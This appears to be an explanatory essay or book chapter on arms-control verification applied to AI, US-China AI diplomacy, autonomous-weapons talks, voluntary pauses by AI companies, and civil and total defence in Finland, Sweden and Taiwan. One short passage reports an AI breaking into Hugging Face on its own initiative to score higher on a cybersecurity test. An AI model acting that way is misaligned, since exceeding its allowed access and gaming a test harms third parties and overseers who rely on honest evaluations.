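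*Common security* is the doctrine that rivals can be safe only together. The phrase became well known in 1982 as the title of a report by an international commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister. Its members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who advised Soviet leaders on the United States. The commission argued that neither superpower could win a nuclear war or shield itself from the other's missiles. Each therefore depended on the other staying calm, because if fear led Moscow to make a mistake, Americans would die too.

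Ten years later, Ashton Carter, William Perry and John Steinbruner worked out a more practical version in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (1992). Under *cooperative security*, states agree to force limits, openness and inspection so that nobody can assemble the forces for a surprise attack. Perry and Carter both later ran the Pentagon, and neither wanted the United States to be weak.

These arrangements have to include the likely enemy, unlike an alliance against an outsider. They also differ from disarmament because each state keeps what it needs to defend itself. The Palme Commission hoped for deep cuts eventually, but one of its best-known proposals would only have removed battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip of central Europe, 150 kilometres deep on each side.

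The small democracy and its larger neighbour might agree to keep their tanks 100 kilometres from the border and let each other's officers count them. The neighbour would still have ten times as many tanks, but it would need time to bring them forward, and the officers would notice. This can work without trust, provided the democracy detects cheating early enough to respond. Past treaties differ greatly in how well they made that possible.

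### Missiles and germs

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on the Cold War agreements on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The main agreement was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

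Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being cut up, crushed or blown up, and could visit the listed sites at short notice. American inspectors were also stationed for 13 years outside the gates of a factory at Votkinsk that had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made a permitted one. Parts of the two missiles looked alike, so the inspectors measured large loads leaving the factory and could X-ray some of them. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same job at a rocket plant in Utah.

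These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later said that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one to make it look legal. The treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers for some other kinds of missile. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Some American officials also wanted to match China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of this type.

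The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans making or keeping germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines.

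In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

| | INF Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A whole class of missile | Germs without a peaceful purpose |
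| Peaceful uses of the same equipment | Some, in space rockets | Vaccines, medicine, research |
| What a cheater must do in the open | Fly the missile hundreds of kilometres | Almost nothing |
| Inspection | Lists, short-notice visits, factory gates | None |
| How the cheating came out | Intelligence on test flights | A leak and defectors |

Inspections explain only part of the difference. They had ended before Russia broke the INF Treaty, and American intelligence detected the violation because a missile has to be flown to be tested. Biological weapons are harder to detect, because a fermenter making anthrax looks much like one making vaccine, and a few people can carry the product out of the building. Detection also didn't bring Russia back into compliance, and it kept the missile despite five years of American complaints.

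Some parts of AI development are easy to see, and others are easy to hide. A large data centre is at least as conspicuous as a missile base, but a finished model is a set of files, and a better training method may be simple enough for one engineer to remember.

### What inspectors could check

Advanced AI chips are the easiest thing to count because very few factories can make them. An agreement could begin with each side declaring how many it has. Inspectors would compare these declarations with the factories' sales records, then visit data centres and check a random sample of the chips.

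Inspectors can detect cheating by checking a small random sample of declared chips. Suppose a state declares a million chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for forbidden training. Checking 50 chips at random has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.99^50), and checking 300 has a 95 per cent chance. But these checks can't detect training on chips the state never declared. The servers in the American smuggling case were worth $2.5 billion. At about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be more than 65,000 chips, and a country that already has such a stock could leave it out of its first declaration.

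Satellites can find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Smaller ones are harder to spot. If 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw 130 megawatts, 1,000 would draw only about 1.3 megawatts, no more than a big office building.

**Large training runs.** Training a model means repeating the same kind of calculation an enormous number of times. The usual measure of a run is the total number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to register clusters larger than about 16 H100s. California's law on frontier models uses a line of 10^26. If an H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, hidden chips would reach these two limits after:

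| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

The stricter limit is therefore very hard to enforce with satellites alone. The looser one is easier because a cheater must either use a conspicuous building or wait a long time. Newer chips shorten all these times.

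Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The owner would hand over its records of the training run, and inspectors would pick a random stretch, repeat the calculation from one snapshot and check whether the result matches the next. An owner who had lied about the data or the length of the run would have to invent records that still passed this check, which is very difficult. Inspectors could run the check on sealed computers that report only whether the records match, so they would not get a copy of the model.

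*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. With several layers in place, a state that defeated the chips' security would still have to keep its engineers quiet. But many of these devices have not yet been built or tested against a determined government. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about simpler rules, some of which they think states could check with existing tools.

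A rule that a person must approve each attack is hard to check because an army can change its weapons' software after inspectors leave. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armed forces keep a tamper-proof record of every attack, including the operator's command. Investigators could open the record of a disputed strike without seeing the others. These records would help assign blame after an attack, but they would not reveal in advance that an army planned to switch its drones to full autonomy on the first day of a war.

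Other activities would stay mostly hidden under any of these schemes. A company can discover a more efficient training method on a small cluster, which lowers the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next. A spy can copy a finished model. A state could run large numbers of permitted models to do forbidden research, and inspectors would have to read the models' work to find out. An agreement can slow down a state that cheats and force it to use fewer people and chips, but it can't guarantee that nobody makes progress.

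### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials are far from inspecting each other's chips. Before Donald Trump returned to office, they held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

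Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a standing AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the AI talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

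None of the commitments on Xinhua's list limits either country's AI or provides for inspections. Still, the incident channel could be useful soon. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI had broken into the company Hugging Face on its own initiative to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced his company to pause training. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it, and a telephone call might answer that question.

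The talks may also serve American interests even if they do not lead to a treaty. Former officials told Chow that Washington learns about China's advances and weak points from the talks. Chinese officials presumably learn something about America's too.

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), contrasts Trump's and Xi's statements on AI in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Trump told reporters that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period", while Xi called on 16 July for measures to prevent AI risks. Greminger thinks an agreement needs only a shared sense of danger, not friendship. He supports a light global compact in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and a way to respond together. He cites a recent UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation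 as evidence that states can still agree. But neither agreement required a great power to give up a weapon it thought might decide the next war.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has a clearer demand and support from far more governments. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for negotiations on the subject in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October 2026. Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

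The vote could not start negotiations, because that decision belongs to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty that year. The Peruvian diplomat who was due to chair the relevant committee offered 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

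The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 members told a group of experts to draft an "instrument" over two years, but postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them, and criticised the result as a diluted mandate. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward.

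China's position matters as much as America's, and it is ambiguous. In a 2022 paper, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it would ban, from acceptable ones. But it defined unacceptable weapons as lethal systems that evolve on their own and that no person can stop once they start, which is so narrow that the ban would cover few weapons anyone is planning.

The supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty without the great powers, as other governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty reduced the use of mines around the world, but Russia never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided to leave the treaty so that they could mine their frontiers. If a ban on autonomous drones bound the small democracy but not its neighbour, the democracy would face the same pressure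 to leave. The ban would be worth signing if it covered only weapons the country does not need for its defence, such as drones that hunt people without human approval, and allowed automatic defences against missiles.

Peter Quaranto, in an essay for the Kroc Institute, suggests that countries that won't accept a treaty could start with voluntary steps, alone or in pairs, to keep people in charge of decisions and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The two armies' planned memorandum on crises is one such step.

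### The Paris Call and who stayed out

On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), committing themselves to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models and managing their risks. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The signatories promised outside testing and shutdown mechanisms but set no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

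The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the meeting. Their earlier behaviour suggests why. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. China promotes its own world organisation for AI and has little to gain from a French-led declaration. Meta refused the European Union's voluntary AI code in 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty. Google signed that code, so its absence from Paris is harder to explain.

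On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is very little time for such an agreement. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. But if AI companies are right about how fast their models are improving, a framework that takes ten years may come too late to prevent the harm.

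### Moving first

A government or company can start a cycle of mutual restraint without waiting for a treaty. The American psychologist Charles Osgood described how in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession and carries it out on schedule, whether or not its rival has promised anything. The concession should be easy for the rival to check, and the side that makes it keeps enough weapons to retaliate. If the rival responds in kind, the first side makes a larger concession. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds just firmly enough to restore its position, and later tries again.

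In the race game, a visible sacrifice by one side can make its rival confident enough in that side's restraint to hold back too. It cannot help if the rival would race even when certain that the other side would hold back.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Gorbachev got no such response when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. He extended the pause several times, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Kennedy had made his offer after the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, when both sides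 already wanted a test ban.

Geoffrey Irving's conditional pause, in which a leading company stops its most advanced training and resumes if the others don't follow, is close to Osgood's method. The company would give up sooner, though, because Osgood would have made several small concessions first. The company therefore loses less, but competitors who know the pause will be short may wait for it to end.

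The nearest real case is Anthropic's recent delay in training its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to better secure its model files and improve alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no incident had caused the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next.

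The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and pretraining is only one step towards a better model. Lifland thinks the forecasting model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect.

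The 14-day rule sounds much more modest than the six-week delay, yet it would do more if Anthropic kept to it, because it applies again to every new model:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

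These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and the group has a strong view. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. But its reasoning about the six weeks doesn't depend on that view. Pausing one stage of the work delays the result only a little if everyone involved continues the other stages.

The delay was a weak signal by Osgood's rules because Anthropic announced it after it had begun and asked nothing specific of Beijing in return. Outsiders also can't see it. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would have had a gap anyway, while another expected a whistleblower to expose a fake pause. Amodei notes that the company has begun to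 give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. A public statement from those evaluators would be far more credible than one from him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

Lifland and his colleagues would go much further. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the Chinese government refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

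Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than any American lead, so he thinks China has to slow down too. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, and he spends much less of his essay on other countries. If Lifland is right about the time needed, Amodei's plan fails even if every American company follows it.

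The public would also lose less from a joint slowdown than people often assume. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, points out that both countries could stop training new models and keep running the ones people already use. The character who supports a pause admits that the better objection is that China might agree and then secretly cheat.

### A signatory with a hidden project

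Fear of cheating is one reason to build a coalition of democracies first, as the entente strategy does. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) argues that Amodei's version of this coalition would be too narrow for the dangers Amodei describes. An engineered disease or an AI that escapes control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need to work wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition distrusts, and governments are less likely to obey rules they did not help write. Ryan points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects under it, include rivals as well as friends.

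One objection is that autocracies will cheat, and history supports this concern. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention soon after signing it, and Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders but invaded in 2014 and 2022. An autocracy can also hide more. An American engineer who learns of a secret data centre can tell a journalist, but a Chinese engineer who did so would risk prison.

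Suppose the United States, China and forty other countries, including the small democracy, have agreed to declare their AI chips and keep every training run below 10^26 operations. American analysts then notice that a factory in western China uses 13 megawatts more power than it should need to make its products.

A single warning sign would not be enough to conclude that China is cheating on an agreement. If one signatory in 20 cheats, and the sign appears for 90 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest states, the chance that China is cheating when the sign appears is only 32 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same quality, such as chips missing from sales records, raises the chance to 81 per cent. Inspectors who can enter the suspected building would provide better evidence than either sign.

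Under a coalition of democracies, nobody would have the right to enter sites in China, because China would not be a member and would have broken no promise by refusing. Washington could only spy, tighten its export controls or threaten sabotage. Ryan's argument is strongest here, because a broad agreement would give inspectors a legal right to ask for entry, and a refusal would itself be a warning sign.

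The right to demand an inspection can go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors also need access beyond declared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. It then acquired wider powers. Even when inspectors detect a violation, that may not stop a country from building a weapon. In 1992 the IAEA's chemists found that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

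So finding a hidden project is easier than stopping it, but a treaty could give other countries more time to respond by limiting undeclared chips. As the table of hidden chips shows, a 13-megawatt site would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which leaves time for an inspection, a dispute and a response. A 130-megawatt site would need a month. The limit on undeclared chips therefore matters more than the promise not to train.

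The other signatories also need ways to respond to cheating. They could cut off the cheat's supply of chips or restart their own training, and both depend largely on the companies and allies that a coalition of democracies would bring together. The likelihood of cheating is a good reason to keep these options ready, but not to leave China out of an agreement, since its projects would then be just as hidden and nobody could ask to see them.

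China would need the same assurance about the United States. Its analysts might spot an unexplained power line in Texas, and they would remember that Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative. There is a precedent for letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, though American voters may dislike it. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of the rocket plant in Utah while the two countries still had missiles aimed at each other.

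## Defence by the whole society

Even if inspectors warn a country that a rival is cheating, the country still needs a way to keep its hospitals running if the rival attacks. *Total defence* is national defence that gives planned roles to civil authorities, firms and citizens as well as the armed forces. Its civilian side aims for *resilience*, the ability to keep essential functions going under attack and to recover quickly. Resilience adds to deterrence by denial, because an attacker that can't get its way by cutting off a country's electricity has less reason to try.

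Resilience can be roughly measured by multiplying the share of a service that an attack knocks out by the time needed to restore it. A city that loses all its electricity for two days loses two days' supply. If backup generators maintain 60 per cent of supply but repairs take ten days, the city loses four days' supply. Buying spare transformers and training repair crews may therefore be better than buying more generators, and both help whether the damage came from a missile, a hacker or a storm.

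It must also be clear who is responsible for each repair. The Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025) sets out the vital functions of society, the risks to them and the tasks of each branch of government. Ministers receive a report on the country's security every year.

### Finland

Finland is the real country most like the small democracy, with 5.6 million people and a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia. It lost land to the Soviet Union in the 1940s and spent the Cold War preparing to fight without allies. Péria-Peigné (2026) suggests in *Finland* that no European country has changed its military model less since the Cold War.

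Finnish men have to serve and women may volunteer. Ordinary soldiers serve 165 days, specialists 255, and future officers and non-commissioned officers 347. In 2025 the state called up 28,800 men and found 21,600 of them fit. Of these, 19,400 chose military service and 18,400 finished it. The armed forces reached their target of 20,000 only because 1,640 women volunteered.

Finland's former conscripts join a reserve of about 900,000, from which the country would raise a wartime force of 280,000, according to AFP's *Finland says to raise reservist age to 65* (2025). The age limit rose to 65 in January 2026, which should bring the reserve to a million by 2031. The reserve is less ready than its size suggests, since only about 25,000 reservists, or one in 36, did refresher training in 2024. Péria-Peigné also doubts that Finland has equipment for many more soldiers than the 280,000 it plans to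 mobilise.

In February 2027, Finland will begin teaching some conscripts to recognise and analyse hostile influence campaigns, using data analysis and psychology, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland introduces conscript training in information defence* (2026).

Anyone in Finland who builds a home or workplace larger than 1,200 square metres must include a shelter, so private owners pay for most shelters. An Interior Ministry study, republished by IEU Monitoring (2023), counted 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million people, about 86 per cent of the population. Judging by 245 inspections, 91 per cent would protect people against conventional weapons and 83 per cent against gas and radiation. One large shelter in Helsinki normally serves as a car park, sports centre and playground.

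Owners have 72 hours to get a shelter ready. This is enough time in a slowly building crisis, but people in Ukraine sometimes have only minutes to take cover. In *With an eye on Russia, Finland runs Europe's largest civil defence exercise* (Blackburn, 2026), Asko Muhonen, a retired colonel, concludes from this that people need some protection within easy reach, even if it could not withstand a nuclear attack.

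Muhonen organised that exercise in Kuopio in September 2026. More than 2,000 people rehearsed what they would do if cyberattacks cut off power and water while Russia threatened missile strikes. The head of the local electricity company told Blackburn that nobody can guard against every threat, so people should be able to manage without help for 72 hours. In a 2024 survey, nearly 60 per cent of Finns had put together supplies for this purpose.

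The same company had found stickers on vulnerable parts of its network and feared sabotage. Finland's security service found nothing of concern and said people were now reporting things like reflective stickers from land surveys. A population trained to be watchful will raise some false alarms, which somebody has to investigate calmly.

For longer emergencies, Finland keeps about nine months' worth of grain and five months' worth of oil products, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. The National Emergency Supply Agency manages these stocks with about a hundred staff, because companies do much of the work. Importers of medicines and some other goods must keep more than a month's supply. About 1,500 companies and organisations also plan voluntarily in groups called pools, which cover areas such as ports, electricity and the media. If food ran short, shops would ration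 it by limiting how much each customer could buy.

Other duties are compulsory. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Critical Infrastructure Protection and Crisis Resilience Act* requires firms that provide essential services to assess their risks, plan for disruption, act on the plan and report incidents that could interrupt the service.

The stockpiles are cheap. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* puts their annual cost at €40 million. Excluding the cost of capital, they cost €4.53 per resident. Most of that capital is in a fund of about €2 billion. According to Caruna's *The strategic stockpile fee included in the electricity tax will increase*, the government raised the electricity fee that helps pay for the system in April 2026, from 0.013 to 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year now pays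 €8.50 before tax instead of €1.30.

Finland also trains the civilians who would make decisions in a crisis. Since 1961, its National Defence Courses have brought together politicians, executives, scientists and journalists for three and a half weeks at a time. Participants visit bunkers and barracks, then act as ministries responding to events such as damaged undersea cables or a failure at a nuclear power station. Because they train together, ministers and company heads may already know each other when a real crisis occurs. Colless (2025), in *How did the parliamentarian, the rapper and the comms head end up*, reports 800 nominations for 200 places that year and more than 10,500 former participants.

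The system is weakest in cyberdefence, where AI is likely to do the most damage. In 2025 the supply agency surveyed 140 companies critical to the country's supplies and found their cyber capabilities no better than in 2022. Attackers had become more capable in those three years, and cyberdefences, unlike stored grain, become outdated unless companies keep improving them.

### Sweden and the European Union

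Sweden had a similar system during the Cold War and dismantled much of it afterwards. It stopped peacetime conscription in 2010, resumed planning for total defence in 2015 and brought conscription back in 2017. All residents aged 16 to 70 now have a duty to contribute in an emergency. Patria's *How Finland’s comprehensive security model became Europe’s new standard* describes Sweden's revived civilian service, in which people with suitable skills can be sent to work for rescue services or electricity suppliers.

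The parts Sweden never removed are in better shape. *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, a guide from the country's civil defence agency, MCF, reports around 64,000 shelters with room for seven million people, about two-thirds of the population. Maintaining a shelter is far easier than replacing a generation of trained reservists. The armed forces want their annual budget to rise from 165 to 182 billion kronor by 2030, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *The Swedish Armed Forces request increased budget*.

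The European Union's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 spreads some of these ideas to countries that have never had total defence. It drew on a report by Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland. Its 30 actions include encouraging households to keep supplies for at least 72 hours, building shared stockpiles, teaching preparedness in schools and holding regular exercises across Europe. But the EU can't conscript anyone or order a city to build shelters, so results depend mainly on national governments.

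### Taiwan

The threats Taiwan faces are the most similar to those that writers on AI worry about. China claims the island, and undersea cables carry most of Taiwan's international communications. In February 2023, ships cut both cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands beside the Chinese coast. Taiwanese officials blamed two Chinese vessels but could not prove that the crews had acted deliberately. Repairs took about 50 days.

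In the meantime, a microwave radio link initially carried about 2.2 gigabits a second. Shared equally among some 14,000 residents, that is about 160 kilobits a second each, enough for a telephone call but not for ordinary video. In *Speech at LSE IDEAS* later that year, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said the ministry was adding links through several satellite operators and warned against relying too much on one provider, as Ukraine had. Satellites can keep a government and its emergency services connected, but they can't replace the cables for everyone.

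Taiwan has also begun to punish people who damage cables. In June 2025 a court jailed a Chinese captain for three years after his ship cut a cable to the Penghu islands. Prison terms may deter careless or freelance crews, but they are unlikely to deter a navy.

Tang, a programmer and former activist, is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. In an interview on archive.tw, a site that publishes transcripts of Tang's conversations, Tang argues more broadly that freedom and security are "mutually reinforcing". For example, a state that collects everyone's personal data in one place creates a tempting target for hackers. Taiwan is therefore developing a digital wallet that lets people prove they are adults without giving their age or name, so citizens keep more privacy and hackers find less to steal.

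Tang applies the same reasoning to false information. Officials, teachers and journalists try to warn people about a likely deception before it spreads, which Tang calls "pre-bunking", and answer rumours with jokes, instead of ordering platforms to remove false information. During the pandemic, when people were arguing about whether masks worked, the government circulated a picture of a dog with a message both sides could accept, that a mask reminds you to wash your hands. Tang says water use then rose, though many things could have caused that.

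The clearest example of deliberation concerns fraudulent adverts that used faked videos of famous people. In another interview on archive.tw, Tang describes how the government texted about 200,000 random numbers and chose a representative sample from those who volunteered. They met online in groups of ten, while software prompted quiet members to speak and language models summarised what the groups agreed on. The participants wanted advertisers to sign their adverts digitally and platforms to pay for losses caused by unsigned ones. If a foreign platform refused, the government could slow its connections. Parliament turned these ideas into law within months.

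Independent evidence supports some of Tang's methods. Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman (2023) compared professional fact-checkers with Cofacts, a Taiwanese service where volunteers check messages people have received. The volunteers were usually faster and about as accurate. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested pre-bunking with short videos on YouTube and found that viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising manipulation. The gain was small and measured within a day, but such videos can reach millions of people cheaply.

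The results for the whole country are less clear. Tang said in 2025 that adverts with deepfakes had essentially disappeared. But that May the digital ministry fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, over adverts that did not fully disclose who was behind them, and Taiwanese people went on losing billions of Taiwan dollars a month to fraud of all kinds. Tang also says Taiwan has unusually little political hatred, yet in the summer of 2025 campaigners forced votes on removing 31 opposition legislators, who all kept their seats. In 2024 Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing strongly opposed, but nobody can tell how the vote would have gone without the fact-checkers.

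Tang's claim about freedom and security is therefore persuasive for personal data and public debate, where openness helps people find mistakes and leaves less for attackers to steal. But it doesn't apply to everything a threatened country does. In 2024 Taiwan lengthened compulsory military service from four months to a year, so conscripts who don't want to serve give up some freedom for security.

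### Making a country ungovernable

A population can also keep resisting after its army has lost. The American political scientist Gene Sharp explained how in *Civilian-Based Defense* (1990). An occupier needs local people to drive trains, collect taxes, teach children and enforce orders. If enough of them refuse, the occupier has to replace them or coerce them one by one. In *civilian-based defence*, a country plans and practises this refusal before any invasion, so that a likely occupier can see it would gain little.

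Norwegian teachers did something similar without much preparation. In 1942 Vidkun Quisling's Nazi-backed government ordered them to join a new union that would bring Nazi ideology into schools. Most refused. The authorities arrested more than a thousand and sent hundreds to labour in the Arctic, but the others held out and Quisling gave up the plan. The teachers kept Nazism out of the classroom, but the occupation lasted until Germany's defeat.

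People who refuse to work for an occupier still need food. When French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's industrial Ruhr region in 1923, the German government printed money to support striking workers, which made a ruinous inflation worse. It called off the resistance within nine months. Stockpiles like Finland's would therefore help a population resist, if the resisters could keep control of them.

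Lithuania adopted Sharp's ideas while breaking away from the Soviet Union. In January 1991, Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, most of them at the television tower, but unarmed crowds surrounded the parliament and the troops did not storm it. The next month, the parliament asked citizens to respond to any full occupation with disobedience and non-cooperation. Audrius Butkevičius, who was in charge of defence, reportedly said of Sharp's book, "I would rather have this book than the nuclear bomb." But Lithuania later joined NATO and brought back conscription, and the civil resistance strategy its parliament adopted in 2022 includes both armed and unarmed resistance.

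The best-known statistics on such campaigns come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Chenoweth updated the figures in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020):

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
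|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% |

Both methods have become less successful, though nonviolence has kept its advantage. Chenoweth attributes much of the decline to smaller campaigns. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Governments also learned from each other how to divide and outlast protesters. Chenoweth had earlier found that campaigns almost never failed once 3.5 per cent of the population took an active part, which would be 175,000 people in the small democracy. This pattern comes from past cases and has exceptions, so it does not guarantee that a planned defence would succeed.

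Most of these campaigns were against their own country's government. Its soldiers spoke the protesters' language and might have cousins in the crowd, so some refused to shoot. Foreign troops have fewer such ties. In the campaigns over territory that Chenoweth and Stephan studied, including those against occupiers, nonviolent resistance had only a slight advantage over violent resistance, and no nonviolent campaign for secession had succeeded. The 53 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the small democracy's chances against its neighbour.

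Kherson, in southern Ukraine, is a recent example. After Russian troops took the city in March 2022, thousands of unarmed residents protested in the streets. The soldiers used tear gas and gunfire, seized organisers and mostly ended the open protests within weeks. Other residents refused to work for the occupiers or secretly sent information to the Ukrainian army, which recovered the city that November.

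### Whether AI replaces the people an occupier needs

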